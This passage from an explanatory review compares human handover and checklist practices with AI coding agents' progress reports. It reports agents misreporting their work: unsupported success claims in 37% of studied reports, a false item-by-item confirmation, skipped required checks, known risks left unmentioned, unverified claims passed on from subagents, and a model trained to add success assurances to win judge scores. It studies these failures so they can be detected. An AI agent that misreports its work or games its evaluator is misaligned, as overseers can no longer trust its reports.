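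Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, the shift and the month. (One hospital's counts of changed drafts are identical for October and November on all three shifts, so at least one month's figures are probably wrong.) This shows that many nurses did not simply accept the drafts, but not whether they were correcting dangerous errors or improving the wording. Chen and colleagues did not measure how accurate the final documents were or whether patients were harmed.

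The amount of editing a summary receives is a poor measure of its accuracy. In a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, doctors who didn't know who had written each hospital summary changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* takes this as a sign that the AI-written summaries were better, but the study also found that they contained more invented statements than the doctors' summaries. The editors had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three to edit a pair of summaries, and a hurried reader can easily miss an error in clear prose.

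Editing doesn't always save much time either. The Stanford doctors believed that the drafts saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the computer logs recorded a saving of three minutes at most. The doctors also reported less burnout, perhaps because correcting a draft feels easier than starting from nothing. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 eye doctors wrote documents about simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts took longer over referrals. They finished discharge summaries 59 seconds sooner on average, but the confidence interval runs from 151 seconds sooner to 32 seconds later.

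A larger randomised trial, the University of Pennsylvania's *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions Trial (SHIFT)*, covers handovers between hospital doctors when one takes over a ward at the end of another's rotation. The target enrolment is about 90 doctors, half of whom get a button that drafts the handover from recent notes. The trial's registry entry gave July 2026 as the completion date, but the university had not published results by early December.

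The main outcome is the time doctors spend writing. The researchers also plan to ask receivers to rate the handovers, as an exploratory measure. Given the experience with the Chicago interns, good ratings would be weak evidence that the drafts work. Asking receivers what they think is most important about each patient would be a better test and add only a few minutes per handover.

### Combining the log with the worker's account

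Most of these systems draft from the patient's record alone. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) combine computer logs with what the outgoing worker remembers. Their participants worked on a simulated task with many parts, under time pressure and with interruptions, and wrote a handover report before finishing the task.

Suppose the log shows that someone locked a storeroom at 10:04, but the worker writes that it is open. A language model that reads both might choose one version without mentioning the other. Bishop and colleagues' software first turns both sources into short statements of fact, matches those about the same object, removes outdated ones and flags conflicts. It also records each fact's source. A language model then writes the report from the reconciled facts.

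The researchers tested this on 13 unfinished tasks. They estimated how much searching each report would save the next person and how much its errors would mislead that person. Reports based on both sources were more useful than those based on either alone. The software's reports were about as useful as summaries written by a model that simply read both sources, and they contained much less misinformation. A version that put outstanding needs first, with where to go to meet them, fit more useful information into the same length than one that listed everything.

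The study covered only thirteen tasks, and nobody took over any of them, so the benefit to a receiver was calculated rather than observed. The method also depends on what the computer happens to log. The workers' own reports contained much advice on how to tackle the rest of the task, but the logs had not recorded it and the researchers' scoring gave no credit for it.

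## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI agents

The nine cases differ most in what happens after someone writes the report. In some, another person must check it against the work before anything else can proceed, while in others this check happens only if a busy reader is curious enough to do it.

| Case | Practice | Failure it targets | Who checks the report, and against what | Evidence |
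|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken handovers and radio calls | Read-back | The receiver mishears a message or misses its point | The giver, against what they meant | Good for correcting errors on the radio, little on harm |
| I-PASS | Five-part handover, with training and observation | Warnings and plans get lost at shift change | The receiver, by summarising, and senior doctors, against a scoring form | Good that doctors adopt it, mixed on harm to patients |
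| Refinery shift logs | Fixed headings | The next shift misjudges the state of the plant | The next shift, against the plant | Weak: accidents and one small experiment |
| Boeing door plug | A removal record that cancels earlier approval | Nobody restores a part after opening it | An inspector, against the plane | Weak: one thoroughly investigated accident |
| Change management | Review before a change | A dangerous change looks routine | An engineer or manager, against a specification | Weak, both for and against approval boards |
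| Commit messages and pull requests | Written reasons for a change | Reviewers misunderstand the code | The reviewer, against the diff | Fair for detecting mismatches, none on preventing them |
| Clinical trial outcomes | Declaring changes to a public plan | Researchers pick the outcome that looks best | Editors or outsiders, against the plan | Strong for finding undeclared changes, weak for preventing them |
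| Reporting one's own errors | Protection from punishment | People hide mistakes | Often nobody, though inspectors have used medical records | Good for finding hazards, weak on how much protection helps |
| Notes by AI systems | Progress files and drafted handovers | The next session or clinician lacks the background | The next session, by running the program, or a clinician, against the patient's record | Weak: developers' experience and studies of the text |

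Researchers have been better able to find faulty reports than to show that better ones prevent harm. They can compare a hundred operation reports with videos of the operations, but deaths from a bad handover are rare and hard to recognise. The engineering cases also start from disasters, so they can show how a missing record contributes to an accident, but not how often it does.

### Five practices compared

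Five practices recur across the cases: fixed fields, recording work as it is done, records that trigger a check, read-back by the receiver, and comparison with evidence that the writer of the report didn't produce.

Fixed fields work best when the form's designer foresaw what would matter. Detailed headings seemed to help in Durban, where the researchers had designed the breakdowns to fit the headings, but Buncefield's form left out two of the three pipelines. Advice for agents conflicts. The Linux kernel project has a set step for stating what an AI assistant could not do, while Gong and colleagues advise users to avoid template-based prompts. They didn't compare agents with and without templates, so their advice is a guess. A specific question, such as "Which tests did not run?", is at least harder to answer with stock phrases than the heading "Testing".

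A required field in a report can also make omissions easier to catch, because an agent that wants to hide a skipped test has to make a false claim. If it writes "none" under "Skipped", software can compare that answer with the test output.

The cases differ on when to write. American drug makers must document each step as they do it, while a pilot has ten days to send NASA a report. Both rules make sense, because drug makers need exact details, whereas NASA mainly needs pilots to be willing to report at all. An agent's software logs each command as it runs, so forgetting is a smaller problem than writing too early, as Copilot did when it left plans in pull requests that it never finished. An agent should note an assumption when it makes it, but describe its results only after the last edit.

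A record that triggers a check, as Boeing's removal record would have, doesn't rely on the reader being curious. But someone still has to start the record and act on it, and at Rogers the low risk rating meant that nobody senior had to act. DORA's surveys are weak evidence against approval boards, but Flixborough supports consulting an outsider.

The results for read-back also seem to conflict, but the air traffic radio studies counted corrected mistakes, while the Argentine trial counted injured patients. Controllers corrected two-thirds of pilots' read-back errors, but preventable harm didn't fall in the Argentine units where almost all receivers learned to summarise. Read-back could correct many misunderstandings that would never have hurt anyone.

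Checking reports against an independent record has been the most successful way to find errors. It exposed the painted-over rivets at Boeing and the undeclared outcomes in medical journals. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports by coding agents this way and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support.

They then automated the comparison with FaithDetector, which has a model look for the kinds of fault they had seen in earlier reports, such as an overstated success. FaithDetector scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. But the trace has to be independent, because an agent's own progress file may just repeat the mistake in its report.

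### How often agents' reports mislead

The 37% is far above the 1.7% that Gong and colleagues' formula flagged. Other researchers have also found low rates. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests on small projects where a shortcut would make the job look finished. Most of the 14 agent configurations had no runs, out of 12, in which the agent both took the shortcut and reported success.

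These figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues counted a report if one claim went beyond the evidence, even when the code was fine. The formula measured gross mismatches with the diff, and the small projects tested one kind of dishonesty. A manager deciding whether to trust "all tests pass" should pay most attention to the 37%, because it comes from everyday sessions and covers such claims.

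Admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 admissions of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 13%, because at that rate a sample of 21 would contain no false ones about 5% of the time (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). Even so, a reviewer with little time should check the claims of success first.

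### The surgical safety checklist

The largest test of a fixed form comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and the sponge count. The team confirms them aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison at 101 of them.

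| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Number before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (could be chance) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (could be chance) |
| Introduction | A local leader, training and a full-time data collector at each site | Most hospitals had some teaching, but the province required no team training |
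| Evidence of use | All six measured safety steps done for 34.2% of patients, then 56.7% | Hospitals reported 98% or more from mid-2010 |

In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, thought the Ontario study was too small to detect a modest benefit because many of the operations, including the roughly one-fifth that were on eyes, hardly ever kill anyone. His objection is reasonable, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. That range allows for a useful improvement but excludes anything like a halving. Leaving out the minor operations doesn't reveal such a large effect either. Among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths went from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could also be chance.

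His other explanation is that many teams didn't use the checklist. British hospitals claimed almost universal adoption, but observers found that teams followed the critical elements in only 9% of operations. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, suspected the same in Ontario. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his view that "the person responsible for documentation will ensure that all boxes are ticked".

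Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use of the checklist may explain their result. But nobody watched the operations in Ontario to see how staff used it. If people credit the checklist with every success and blame the staff for every failure, no result can count as evidence against the checklist.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. At one of the eight hospitals, staff already carried out all six measured steps for 94% of patients, and that share didn't change. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0% there, so something else must have caused the drop. It may have been the introductions and briefings, which Haynes and colleagues couldn't measure, a general improvement, or staff taking more care because they were in a study. They found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the fall in complications, but staff knew about the study even when no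 observer was present.

The two sides were still arguing in 2019, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Haynes and Gawande pointed to Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a long, well-supported programme, while deaths among patients who had no operation showed no such change. Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick cited a stepped-wedge trial in two hospitals that found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. The trial left out patients whose teams hadn't used the checklist. Urbach and Dimick also noted that deaths in South Carolina fell only in hospitals that completed a safety programme, not across the state, and such hospitals probably differ from the rest in other ways.

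*Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but the paper rated confidence in them as critically low. A halving of deaths now looks implausible for well-equipped hospitals. A smaller benefit is plausible where teams have the training and time to discuss the items, but there is little reason to expect one where a province only orders hospitals to fill in the form.

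### Ticked boxes

Checklist records can overstate what a team did. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the checklist that a nurse had filled in on a computer. The records showed 89% of the items as done, but the video showed that the teams had completed only 47%.

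An item counted as done only if somebody mentioned it aloud at the right time, so teams may have checked some of the missing items silently. Silent checks can't explain the missing closing reviews, because nine teams skipped the whole review. The records show the review as done in 42 of the 45 operations (93%), so at least six of those entries were false.

Agents do something similar. In a case from Tang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent answered that all ten items were in place and the feature worked. The ten confirmations made the claim look more thorough, but it was false. When the user tried the feature, they immediately got an error because the database lacked a column.

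Agents also skip checks that their instructions require. *VISTA* (2026) tested agents that had to build websites from a design and compare each page with it. 73.0% of runs showed no sign of that comparison. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that at least 10 of 32 reviews of agents' work found faulty checking, such as claims that every check had passed when some had failed. Some agents also left required lines out of their final summaries.

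Asking for a fact instead of a ticked box should help. "Expected blood loss: ___ ml" makes the surgeon think of a number, and "Tests run, with the time" gives software something to compare with the log. People and agents can also invent these answers, so somebody still has to check a sample.

### How agents differ from human workers

The man who filled the tower at Texas City had gone home by the time his colleague needed him. An AI agent doesn't tire or leave, and its software can keep a complete log. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these advantages could help. They wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened in 37 coding tasks, such as which test scripts the agent created and what each one did. A language model then answered the questions using different materials.

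| Who answered, and from what | Average score |
|---|---|
| A reader with the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| A reader with everything shown on the terminal | 73.6% |
| A reader with the full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself | 93.6% |

The agents could answer nearly all the questions, but their reports had included only about half of the answers. Not all of this information mattered, but the gap was almost as wide for questions that two models rated as relevant to a supervisor. In one task, the agent had noticed that changing the password for some types of user account could cause a server error on the user's other devices. The agent left this out of its reports, and a supervisor would have been unlikely to think of asking about it.

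Xu and colleagues found that adding a passing mention to reports that had been too vague didn't help readers either. Adding the supporting evidence raised scores by about 19 percentage points, though the researchers chose that evidence knowing the answers. The readers were also models, and a person would probably remember less.

When a doctor in Atlanta took the trouble to send a message about a patient, the message itself was a warning. An agent can write five paragraphs about every task with almost no effort, so the reader can't tell from a report's length which task deserves attention. Xu and colleagues had a model that knew the full record rewrite reports at the same length, and readers' scores rose by only about eight points. A short report therefore works best if the reader can also question the agent or search its log.

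Those questions take up the reader's time, which may be the scarcest resource. Yang and colleagues followed up claims that users had challenged. Resolving each claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time the user spent reading and typing.

An agent can also lose its advantage when a new session starts. If all it has is a note that reads "payments tested", it may repeat this to the user without any new evidence. Claims can pass between agents in the same way. Anthropic has acknowledged, as Smyth and colleagues point out, that its Opus 5 model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. An agent should therefore name the source of any claim it inherits, as in "Tuesday's notes say payments were tested, but I found no test run."

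The biggest difference is what the writer has at stake. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape observes that a pilot goes down with the plane, while patients bear nearly all the consequences of medical mistakes. An agent has no licence to lose and no colleagues to face, so a waiver like the FAA's offers it nothing. Its habits come from training, which can reward the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the judging model but did not make the predictions more accurate. For an agent, the closest equivalent to the waiver is the kind of training OpenAI tried with confessions.

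### One task, from request to report

Suppose the manager of a library's website gives an agent this task: "Members get reminder emails for books they have already returned. Stop that, and run all the tests."

The agent finds a function that lists each member's loans and changes it to leave out returned books. It writes a test and runs all 212 of the project's tests at 10:37. Of these, 209 pass, and three can't run because the agent can't reach the library's payment service. At 10:42 it tidies one more line of code. It then drafts a report: "Fixed the reminder bug and added a test. All tests pass."

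Before the manager sees the agent's draft report, the software that runs the agent compares it with the log. The software finds an edit after the last test run and three tests that never ran, so it sends the agent back to test again and correct the claim. No command records what the agent assumed, so the agent has to provide that information by filling in five fields.

| Field | What the agent writes | Cases that support the field | How strongly |
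|---|---|---|---|
| Done | "Returned books no longer trigger reminders, and a new test confirms it. After my last edit, 209 of 212 tests passed." | Agents' reports compared with their logs | Strongly, for catching false claims |
| Changed beyond the request | "The fines page uses the same function, so returned books no longer appear there either." | The door plug and undeclared trial outcomes | Strongly that people leave such changes out, weakly that a field makes them declare more |
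| Skipped | "Three tests of the fines page, because I can't reach the payment service." | The blank work card at Continental Express and the Durban logs | Weakly: one accident and one small experiment |
| Assumed | "The fines page should list only books that are still out." | The Flixborough bypass, which staff assumed was routine plumbing | Weakly: one accident |
| Not checked | "The fines page with payments connected. Run the three tests there before release." | I-PASS action lists and the Chicago interns, who took in tasks better than plain facts | Moderately for human receivers, untested for agents |

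The manager reads the assumption and sees that it is wrong, because a member who returns a book late still owes a fine, and the agent has just removed those fines from the page. The first draft gave her no reason to check. The diff might not have helped, because the edit is a single line that looks sensible. Of the tests, only the three that didn't run could have caught the mistake.

If she gets 40 such reports a day, she may never reach the fourth row. The agent should therefore start with the question she has to decide: "Should the fines page still list books that came back late?" Because the edit affects fines, the project could also require approval from whoever maintains that part of the code, even if the agent's report doesn't mention it.
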